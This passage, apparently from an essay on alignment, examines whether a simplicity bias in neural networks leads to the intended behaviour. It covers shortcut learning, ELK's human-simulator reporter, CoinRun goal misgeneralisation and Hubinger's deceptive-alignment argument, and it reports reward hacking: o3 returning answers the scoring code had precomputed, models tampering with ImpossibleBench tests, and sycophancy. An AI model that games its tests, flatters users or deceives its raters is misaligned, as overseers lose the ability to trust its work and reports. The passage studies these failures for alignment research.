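A network can represent a cue without using it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, returned to the stacked images and varied how often the top half agreed with the label. With perfect agreement, the networks got every image wrong in at least one group where the halves disagreed, much as Shah and colleagues would expect. But when the agreement was 99% or 95%, a simple classifier trained on the networks' internal values could recover nearly all the information needed to classify the lower half. This worked well even with perfect agreement if the lower half was a second digit or a piece of clothing.

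The same team trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combined birds with separate backgrounds. The table shows accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a network handled worst, and then accuracy after the researchers replaced the background with plain grey:

| Training images where background matches bird | Worst combination | Worst bird type on grey |
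|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds almost equally well in all three cases, but they gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues largely corrected this after the main training by retraining only the last layer on a small set of disambiguating images, in which the background didn't predict the bird. The bird networks started from weights pretrained on a large image collection, which may account for some of their ability to recognise birds, though the stacked-image networks weren't pretrained.

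This repair has limits. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tests it on another version of the stacked images, in which the digit always matched the label. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, still well below the 88% baseline, probably because earlier layers had lost some information about the photographs. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the misleading one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) adds that a network stops learning more about a misleading cue once the intended feature predicts the label better. But if the misleading correlation is strong, the weights that serve it stay large even after long training. In Pearce and colleagues' task, the noise weights did shrink, probably because the noise digits were useless on new strings, whereas a misleading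 cue keeps helping on most of the training data.

How much a network relies on a cue also depends on how easily it can extract that cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability and separate it from predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label. They trained a convolutional network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both hinted at the class. When the circle took up much more of the image, the network relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even when the square was more predictive. "Go by the circle" and "go by the square" are equally short rules in English, so the preference came from the circle's size. This could explain why classifiers so often use backgrounds, which fill most of a picture.

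In related tests on lists of numbers, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the available cue, while linear models had hardly any. This is consistent with the earlier linear example, in which the proxy and the intended feature agreed on every ordinary training example. In these tests the two cues sometimes disagreed, so a linear model could learn from the data how much to rely on each one.

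Later work also revised the well-known claim that convolutional networks classify mainly by texture, while people go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues had drawn that conclusion from tests on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture in those pictures also covered the background, which strengthened its signal, and that it contained pieces of outline. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy after the same shuffling.

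The same network design kept 62% when trained with a modern recipe, so the weakness came largely from the training. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depend more on colour, and networks for remote sensing more on texture. The order of preference that Scimeca and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks.

### How many examples a longer rule needs

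These experiments show that a network's choice depends on both simplicity and accuracy, but not how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an exchange rate based on a two-part code. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of images that they already have. The first part of the message states a rule for predicting the labels, and the second part supplies whatever the rule leaves uncertain. Leaving out a cost that is the same for every rule, the expected length of the message is

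*L* + *N* × *e*

where *L* is the length of the rule in bits, *N* is the number of training examples and *e* is the excess, the number of bits per example that the rule needs beyond what the best possible predictor would need. The theory treats a network as if it chose the rule with the shortest total message.

Suppose the intended rule is 3,000 bits longer than a proxy but saves 0.02 bits per example. The intended rule gives the shorter message once there are more than 3,000 / 0.02 = 150,000 examples. If the proxy predicts every training label just as well, the intended rule saves nothing, and its message stays 3,000 bits longer however much data there is.

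The formula also shows that the intended rule needs more data to beat the proxy when exceptions are rarer. If the proxy is wrong on one example in 10,000 and the intended rule is always right, the proxy uses about 0.0015 more bits per example. The intended rule then needs about 2 million examples, including about 200 exceptions. If the proxy is wrong on one example in 100, the intended rule needs only about 37,000 examples, including about 370 exceptions. The first dataset is 55 times as large, but the two contain fairly similar numbers of exceptions, much as in the linear model.

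### Too little data and too much

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as 5 or higher, or below 5, using its shape or, less reliably, its colour. In one version, the shape always gave the right label and the colour matched it 75% of the time. By the formula, a rule based on colour leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more, so learning the intended rule requires a minimum amount of data.

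The second version also limited how accurate a network could be by reading the digits. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits would match only 85% of them. The images came from two sources. In one, red meant "5 or higher" and green meant "lower", and in the other the meanings were reversed, so colour was useless to a network that didn't know the source. But the edge of each image carried one of 100 small patterns, 50 for each source. A network that memorised the patterns could identify the source and then read the label from the colour, even when the label had been flipped.

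With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied mostly on the digit's shape. With more data, they switched to the patterns. The pattern rule is a general solution because it works on new images from the same two sources, where it is more accurate than the intended rule. It would fail on a third source with new patterns.

An invented example shows how the two limits fit together:

| Rule | Length in bits | Excess bits per example |
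|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Intended rule | 4,000 | 0.01 |
| Source-specific rule | 24,000 | 0 |

The intended rule gives the shortest message when there are between 150,000 and 2 million examples. With fewer examples the shortcut gives the shortest message, and with more the source-specific rule does. If the source-specific rule took only 5,000 bits, it would start to give a shorter message than the shortcut at about 133,000 examples, before the intended rule could. The intended rule would then not give the shortest message at any dataset size.

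More data helps prevent training from favoring a proxy that is simpler and less accurate than the intended rule, but it makes the problem worse if the proxy is more complex and more accurate on the training distribution.

Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks gave up a noisier colour cue sooner, and they took longer to adopt the patterns when there were more of them to memorise. The agreement is impressive. However, the researchers estimated the length of each rule by training similar networks on one cue at a time and adding up their extra loss until they had learned it, so a "short" rule is one that such a network learns from few examples. The theory predicts how cues compete from how quickly networks learn each one separately, so it doesn't show that networks follow an independent standard of simplicity.

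The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the theory assumed that each candidate rule used a separate set of features. Real networks can mix cues, and even the small networks in this experiment switched rules gradually over a range of dataset sizes.

### The formula from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, leads to a similar trade-off. It applies to Bayesian inference, which gives each weight setting a probability based on its plausibility before training and its fit to the data. For a region of weight settings around one solution, the negative logarithm of that probability is approximately

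*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*

plus a constant that is the same for all regions. Here *n* is the number of examples, the loss is the average per example, and λ is the local learning coefficient (not the weight-decay strength that the same letter stood for earlier). A lower total means a more probable region. Broad regions have a low λ. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, so a gap of 50 is like having 100 more parameters to determine.

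Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the formula to a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one, which has the lower loss. The aligned solution becomes more probable when

*n* / ln *n* > (gap in λ) / (gap in loss)

If the loss gap is 0.001 and the λ gap is 50, the right-hand side is 50,000, and the two solutions are equally probable near *n* = 670,000. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured either gap for an aligned system.

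| Examples | Advantage of the aligned solution from its lower loss | Advantage of the misaligned solution from its lower λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 725 |

The numbers are logarithms of odds, so the preference is nearly absolute on either side of the crossover. With 100,000 examples, the misaligned solution is favored by 476, or odds of *e*^476 to 1. The penalty for a longer rule is fixed in the two-part code, but here the penalty for complexity grows slowly with the data. If the two solutions have the same loss, more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler one.

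Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this to argue that even a perfect specification may not be enough. Suppose developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of rules, and only the aligned behaviour satisfies all of them. With finite data, a simpler behaviour that complies in most cases could still be more probable. They expect methods for shrinking finished models to make this worse, because those methods give up some performance for lower complexity.

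The formula is an approximation for large *n*, and it describes Bayesian inference. Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weight settings instead of considering them all. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore present the application to ordinary training as a hypothesis, in which later training steps correspond to larger values of *n*.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that had to infer a linear rule from a few examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later settled on a memorising solution with a higher one, the reverse of grokking. This suggests that gradient descent can move from simple to complex solutions as the formula describes, but one small task can't show that it usually does, or when a large model would switch.

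### When a simplicity bias helps

The second premise of the optimistic argument was that the simplest solution that fits is a general one. That is plausible when the only alternative is a long list of memorised answers. With other alternatives, a preference for simplicity can help or hurt. In the experiment with 50 numbers, it kept networks from learning a rule that would have been right every time. In the second digit experiment, it delayed their move to the patterns, so they kept using the intended rule for longer.

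Evidence from larger models is mixed in the same way. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. Models with a stronger bias were more accurate on kinds of images that the fine-tuning data didn't cover, where shortcuts would usually do harm. But adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to mislead the model, were resisted better by models with a weaker bias.

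Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best bias for each task. They varied the activation function, the fixed formula that each neuron applies to its input, and kept the version that led to the best accuracy on held-back data. For classifying images, the search found functions close to those already in common use, and accuracy improved little. When the network had to give its answer for the same images as a number on a scale, irregular functions that favoured more complex solutions did better. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap.

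Teney and colleagues also tried their method on grokking tasks, where a suitable activation function could remove the delay before generalisation. They take this as evidence that grokking comes from a mismatch between the architecture and the data. If so, the long delay in the arithmetic experiments suggests that the usual simplicity bias suited those tasks poorly, even though the networks eventually found the right rule.

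## What "intended" adds: labels, rewards and simple proxies

In the second digit experiment by Marty and colleagues, a rule based on edge patterns predicted the labels better than the digit's shape did. More data brought the network closer to the best predictor of the labels and further from reading digits, so whether it helped depends on which of these was the intended solution.

### Three senses of "intended"

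"Intended" can refer to the process that produces the labels, the rule the designers would write down, or the behaviour they want. In modular addition, the three are the same by stipulation. A short program fills in the table, the designers would write down that program as the rule, and they only want the network to output the table's entries.

Suppose instead that a company trains a system to answer medical questions and pays people to mark its answers as good or bad. These raters are tired, have a minute per answer, and tend to trust anything that cites a study. Under the company's written guidelines, they should approve answers that are accurate and complete. The company also wants behaviour that the guidelines leave out, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance before explaining the possible causes. Training on the marks gives the system direct information only about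 the raters. It learns about the guidelines as far as the raters follow them, and about the company's wishes as far as the guidelines express them.

The optimistic argument depends on training reaching the wanted behaviour. Grokking experiments can't show whether training would do so when the labels differ from that behaviour, because in those experiments the labels always match it.

### Solomonoff's theorem

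The best formal support for the optimistic reading comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal predictor for sequences of 0s and 1s. It gives every program that could produce the sequence a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. It then drops the programs that contradict the bits seen so far and predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. No real computer can run this predictor exactly, but it shows what a pure preference for short programs would achieve.

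Let *e*ₙ be the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong value of the *n*th bit. If a program of *k* bits produces the whole sequence, then, in the version given by Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*,

*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + … ≤ *k* ln 2 + *c*

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence.

The proof uses the joint probability that the predictor gives to the bits seen so far. This is always at least about 2^(−*k*), because those bits never rule out the program that produces the sequence. It is also the product of the probabilities 1 − *e*ₙ that the predictor gave to each correct bit. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of terms −ln(1 − *e*ₙ), which can't exceed *k* ln 2 plus a constant. Each *e*ₙ is at most −ln(1 − *e*ₙ), so the sum of the errors has the same bound.

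If the predictor always guesses the more probable bit, every wrong guess uses up at least half a unit of this budget. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of program. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 1,400 wrong guesses in an infinite sequence, apart from the constant. According to the same work, the predictor succeeds in the long run even with a terrible programming language. This makes the "grue" problem somewhat less serious, because a language that favours "grue" can cause only a limited number of extra mistakes.

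The preference for short programs also lets the predictor assign a high probability to a general rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares Solomonoff's scheme with a more traditional one, using the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If 1,000 ravens from a population of a million have been observed and all were black, the traditional scheme gives the hypothesis a probability of only 0.1%. Under Solomonoff's scheme, the probability tends to 1 as black ravens accumulate.

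A version of the theorem covers processes with some randomness. Let *P* be the process that generates the sequence, and *k* the length of a program that computes its probabilities. The predictor's probabilities approach those of *P*, and the expected sum of the squared differences is at most about 0.35*k* plus a constant. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

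In both versions, *k* covers everything in the sequence. A classifier's sequence alternates between inputs and labels, so the limit is small only if the inputs are simple too. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films, where the rule is easy but any realistic description of which films exist would be enormous. They prove a separate limit for the labels alone, which depends on the length of the classifier and not on the complexity of the inputs, provided that the classifier runs within a fixed time. That limit applies to the sum of the squared errors, or of the errors raised to any power above 1. The plain sum of the errors can keep growing for ever, though very slowly, even for a classifier that always answers 0.

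An ideal learner that prefers short programs converges quickly, under weak assumptions, on the process *P* that produces the labels. If raters approve 30% of the false claims that cite a study, the learner's predicted probability of approval for such claims approaches 30%. The theorem doesn't refer to the guidelines or to what anyone wanted. The raters' mistakes are part of *P*, so the learner learns them too.

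The theorem also limits how many mistakes a predictor makes, but not when it makes them. A predictor could get a million training labels right and then make several hundred mistakes in a row on a new kind of input. It would recover, because it sees the correct bit after each prediction. A system in use often doesn't see the correct answer, and then the theorem does not limit its mistakes.

### Answering truthfully or predicting the rater

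The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this worry to question answering in a 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose developers train an AI system to make money and to answer questions about what is going on, such as why someone just wired $1,000 to an account. They train it on questions people can answer reliably and hope it will then honestly answer the ones people can't.

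Answering honestly and predicting what a person would answer both do well in training, but they give different answers to questions that people would get wrong. Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour predicting people. If the training answers contain predictable mistakes, a policy that reproduces them has a lower loss. And if the system's main task already requires a model of people, it can reuse that model, whereas honest answering may need an extra mechanism to translate what the system has worked out into ordinary language. In his experience, a large share of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect training to favour honest answering once models are capable enough, while many alignment researchers doubt that the whole approach can work.

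*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this contrast with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. The developers add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions using the predictor's internal values. The training cases are simple ones in which people can tell what happened from the video. Suppose a thief then puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor can forecast the video correctly only if its internal values somehow reflect the screen. A reporter that is a "direct translator" would use those values and answer that the diamond is gone. A reporter that is a "human simulator" would work out what a person would conclude from the video and answer that the diamond is safe.

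If the people who label the training cases never make a mistake, the two reporters, the human simulator and the truthful translator, have exactly the same loss. A preference for simplicity could then decide between them. It at first seems to favour the translator, because a translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor, while a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world.

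Christiano and colleagues think this advantage could disappear as the predictor grows. The simulator's length depends on the complexity of human reasoning, which stays the same, but the translator gets longer the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor worked with atoms or fields, even "there is a diamond in the room" might need a long translation, with no obvious limit on its length. A complexity penalty could therefore favour honest answers from a small system but human-like answers from a large one.

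They also considered a penalty on computing time, which seems more promising to them because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but it fails if simulating a person takes little enough computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can still earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

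These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of one plausible situation in which it would fail, even if that situation is unlikely. They find it plausible on its face that honest answering would generalise, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. Their counterexamples show that a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee honest answers, but not how often it would fail to produce them.

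### The price of systematic errors

The two-part code from the digit experiments gives an idea of how much rater mistakes matter. In this invented example, raters answer 100,000 yes-or-no questions and get 1% of them wrong in a systematic way, accepting certain false claims because those claims cite a study.

A truthful rule matches 99% of the labels. The best it can do is to give the true answer a probability of 99% every time. A label that matches then takes log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits, and a label that doesn't match takes log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits. In total, the truthful rule needs

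99,000 × 0.0145 + 1,000 × 6.64 ≈ 8,080 bits

beyond its own length. A rule that models the raters perfectly needs no such correction. It gives the shorter message if its description is less than 8,080 bits longer than that of the truthful rule.

The price of being truthful depends on the error rate and the number of labels:

| Labels | Price at 1% systematic errors | Price at 0.1% systematic errors |
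|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 808 bits | 114 bits |
| 100,000 | 8,079 bits | 1,141 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 80,793 bits | 11,408 bits |

More data of the same kind therefore favors the rater model over the truthful rule. The rater model's extra length stays fixed, while each new batch of labels contains more mistakes that only the rater model predicts.

A budget of 8,080 bits is about 1,000 characters of plain text, which is too little to describe how a person thinks. But the competitor doesn't have to be a complete model of a person. "Answer truthfully, but accept claims that cite a study in the following way" could be enough. Such a rule would be wrong only about claims with citations, which is a much milder failure than ignoring everything a person can't see. A complete model of the rater becomes a stronger competitor when raters have so many different weaknesses that a list of patches would be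 longer, or when the network already contains a model of people and can use it with little added complexity. The second condition may well hold for networks pretrained on human writing.

### Cleaner labels, harder cases and random errors

Developers can reduce systematic errors in the labels. If a rater model takes 5,000 extra bits to describe, the truthful rule gives the shorter message for 100,000 labels as long as no more than about 560 of them are systematically wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the errors. Training could penalise only answers that a person considers clearly worse than some alternative, so that arbitrary details of human answers wouldn't matter. A second AI system could point out to raters how they might be wrong, and the raters could leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Developers could also look for the few training examples that push a reporter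 towards simulating people, and then check or discard them.

Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well, and the learner's biases would determine which one training produces. But Christiano and colleagues point out that some label errors are tolerable if those biases favour honesty. They regard the biases as the harder problem and see many promising ways to deal with imperfect data.

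Developers can also add disambiguating examples, in which they know the truth and the rater would be fooled. For instance, they could stage a theft with a fake screen and label it correctly. In the example with 100,000 labels, a rater model that needs 2,000 extra bits still has a lead of about 6,080 bits. It mispredicts every staged case, so about 710 of them would cancel that lead. This works less well if the staged cases are easy to recognise, because a rule could then answer truthfully on those and predict the rater everywhere else. Developers also can only stage deceptions they have thought of.

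Random errors are much less of a problem. If the 1,000 wrong labels come from slips of the finger, no model of the rater can predict which labels are wrong. The rater model then needs the same 8,080 bits of corrections as the truthful rule. Since the rater model is also longer, the truthful rule plus its corrections is the shorter description at any error rate below one half. Using several raters also reduces random errors. If three raters each make independent mistakes 1% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But the majority is wrong as often as each rater if their errors are shared, for example because all three believe claims that cite studies.

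Errors count as random only if nothing in the input predicts them. Marty and colleagues flipped some of their labels at random, but the image's colour and edge pattern together still revealed the flipped label. A real dataset could contain similarly predictable errors, for example if one careless rater rated all the questions on a certain topic.

### CoinRun

A correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended solution either. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only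 reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Outside the training distribution, the agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. They distinguish this from a badly specified reward, where the agent scores well by doing something unwanted. In CoinRun the reward was correct in every level, including the test levels, where the agent scored poorly. Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward.

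An agent crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident, so the share of coins it collects can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at staying alive.

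The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than simply to go right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran on through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But another part of the same system, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The two parts had learned different proxies, and neither had learned to go for the coin.

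When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then handled coins in any position. It had extended the right rule to positions it had never seen, which the disambiguating examples alone did not guarantee.

Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese could appear in a somewhat larger region, the agents still relied on its usual location, and they stopped only when the region was quite large.

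### Preventing goal misgeneralisation

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent to go to the cheese rather than the corner. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the levels, and the best possible score in any level is 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average score may well have produced that agent.

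In their experiments, standard training led to the wrong goal until the share of levels that separated the goal from the proxy reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. In the earlier linear model, the number of disambiguating examples mattered far more than their share. These agents met new levels throughout training, so the number of exceptions they saw kept growing even at a share of 1%. But unlike the linear model, they didn't have to fit each exception, and could keep a proxy that reduced their average reward only a little. The researchers report the effect of much longer training for one task, where it helped only slightly.

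Their remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score there minus the agent's own score. An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and makes the agent train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its score is within that same margin of the best possible on any mix of the levels the adversary can choose from.

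Real adversaries are less thorough, but they helped. In the corner task, when 1% of the levels were informative, standard training failed but every version of the adversary prevented the failure. Given exact regret values, the most flexible adversary performed well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But when it used regret values estimated from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than standard training in the most complex task. If no training level separates the goal from the proxy, the adversary has to be able to create one.

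The method also depends on a reliable reward in those unusual levels. It automates the search for disambiguating examples, but someone still has to supply the right answers. If raters provide the reward and the adversary finds situations that fool them, the agent will train more on the raters' mistakes.

*CoinRun* describes a different approach, in which the agent kept learning on the test levels without receiving any reward there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. The approach helps only if developers can let the system practise on the new kind of input before it matters.

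Predicting which goal an agent will learn would also help. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different target objects. They put each agent in 276 test environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' preferences were largely consistent, although nothing in training required this. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

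Those preferences depended on the agent's whole training history. Agents still valued features of the first target after a second stage in which those features earned no reward. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so swapping the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Finding the simplest goal that fits the latest training data is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will prefer. Brown and Young predicted much of this behaviour with a simple model of how the value of each feature changes during training.

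General rules about which features a trained agent will follow are less reliable. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to find a yellow line, followed colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used small networks in small mazes, and we can't tell from either result which features a language model would follow.

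### Length, agreement and passing tests

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to score new ones. The language model can find simple ways to raise that score. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the increase in reward in three settings came from longer answers. When they rewarded length alone, they still got most of the improvement that training with the reward model had produced.

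Agreement with the user is another simple proxy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

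For programming tasks, developers can avoid rater fatigue by using automatic tests, but a program can pass these without doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions or tampering with the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version. The evaluation organisation METR described a similar case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed. When researchers asked the model whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

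That answer matters for the argument from simplicity. The model could evidently tell the wanted behaviour from the rewarded one, so its failure wasn't due to a lack of a suitable concept. (Learning to exploit rewards may also change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations.)

The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the proxy it learned was not part of the reward. Length and flattery are different because raters do give higher marks to longer and more agreeable answers. A model that learns to produce such answers has learned something true about how its reward is determined, and more ratings from the same people would confirm it. Moving the coin was the remedy for CoinRun, but the remedy for length and flattery is to change the rating process, for instance by paying experts to check the facts.

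### How far the analogy with grokking goes

Training by reward, like grokking, can replace memorisation with a general skill. Langosco and colleagues note that agents trained on too few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail on other levels. Agents trained on varied levels learn to jump over obstacles they have never seen, much as the arithmetic networks learn to fill in unseen cells. But in CoinRun, the agent used this general skill to run past the coin.

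One difference is that rewards don't form a complete table of right answers. A reward only scores what the agent did. It doesn't show what the agent should have done instead or which feature of the situation earned the reward. If an agent reaches both a coin and a wall at the end of a level and gets ten points, the points could equally well be for reaching the coin or for reaching the wall.

The agent's behaviour, or policy, also influences the data it learns from. In the arithmetic experiments, the training equations stayed the same whatever the network answered. But an agent that has learned to run right rarely finds out what happens when it turns back, and a language model that has learned to write long answers gets few ratings for short ones. As an agent relies more on a proxy, it may have fewer of the experiences that could correct it.

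This problem is worse for systems that choose among plans, because they can search for cases where the raters are wrong. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 really protects the diamond perfectly, while one in 1,000 only makes the camera show a perfect result. A system that examines 10,000 plans will find about one that works and ten that only look perfect on camera. If it picks at random among these, it will choose a plan that only looks perfect about ten times out of eleven, even though 99.9% of the plans it examined would not have fooled anyone.

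## Whether the intended goal is itself simple

A system that searches among plans needs some way to rank them, which people usually call its goal. For such systems, the third premise of the optimistic argument is that the simplest goal that does well in training is the one the designers intended. The CoinRun agent did not learn the intended goal, even though "get the coin" is about as short as "go right". Designers of more capable systems want goals like "be honest and helpful" or "act in accordance with human values", and alignment researchers disagree about whether such goals are simple.

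### Describing a goal and pointing to one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that human values are too complex for any short formula to capture. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he gives the example of a powerful system that cares about everything people care about except novelty. Such a system might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. If leaving out one component can do that much damage, only a long and fairly complete description of human values is safe, and a training method that prefers short rules would tend to fail to find it.

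That argument concerns a goal written out from scratch. A goal's description can be much shorter if it can refer to things the system already knows. For someone with an atlas, "the capital of France" identifies Paris in four words, without describing the city. In the earlier notation for program length, *K*(goal) may be enormous while *K*(goal | world model) is small. The second quantity is the length of the shortest program that picks out the goal given the system's knowledge of the world.

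John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, built an optimistic case on this difference in *Alignment by Default* (2020). The case rests on his natural abstraction hypothesis. A tree consists of a huge number of molecules, but only a few facts about them, such as the tree's size and position, affect anything far away. The hypothesis is that such summaries depend mainly on the world and much less on the observer, so people and well-trained networks should end up with roughly the same concepts. Children can learn the word "tree" from a handful of examples, far too few to rule out every other way of grouping objects. This suggests that they have the concept before they learn the word.

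Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural concept even though they are a jumble of drives left over from evolution, because a tree is a jumble of evolved parts too and "tree" is still a natural concept. If "what people want" is also a natural concept, a network trained only to predict data about people would learn it because it improves the predictions. Later training would then only have to connect the concept to the system's behaviour. The labels used in that training could contain some errors, as long as they fit human values better than any other concept the network has. Wentworth gave this outcome a chance of only about 10%.

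Language models have since made the first half of this case more plausible. They can discuss honesty and helpfulness at length, and OpenAI's o3 could tell METR's researchers that its cheating was not what the user wanted. The second half, connecting the concept to behaviour, is weaker. A network that has learned about people also has concepts of reward and approval, and a pointer to either is also short. Where the raters make systematic errors, "what the rater will approve" fits the labels better than the intended goal does.

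Yudkowsky also argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that competence has a relatively simple core, a way of reasoning and planning that works in most domains and for almost any goal. Training can find this core because false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which raise the loss. He sees no comparable core for alignment. A wrong goal that scores perfectly in training produces no error to correct, so he expects abilities to carry over to new situations further than good goals do, as happened in CoinRun.

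His point about missing errors is hard to dispute, since it is underspecification applied to goals. His claim that alignment has no simple core is easier to question. If Wentworth is right about concepts, a short pointer to what people want would be such a core. But its shortness alone wouldn't make training produce it rather than a short pointer to something else.

### A slot for the goal

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, used simplicity to argue that a much worse outcome was likely in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He imagined three kinds of system that all behave perfectly in training and named them after religious figures. A Christ has the designers' goal built in. A Martin Luther has a pointer to wherever the designers' wishes are recorded, as Luther looked to the Bible. A Pascal has a different goal and behaves well because it calculates that doing so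 will serve that goal.

In Hubinger's analysis, the complexity of each system is

complexity of the world model + complexity of the planner + complexity of the goal

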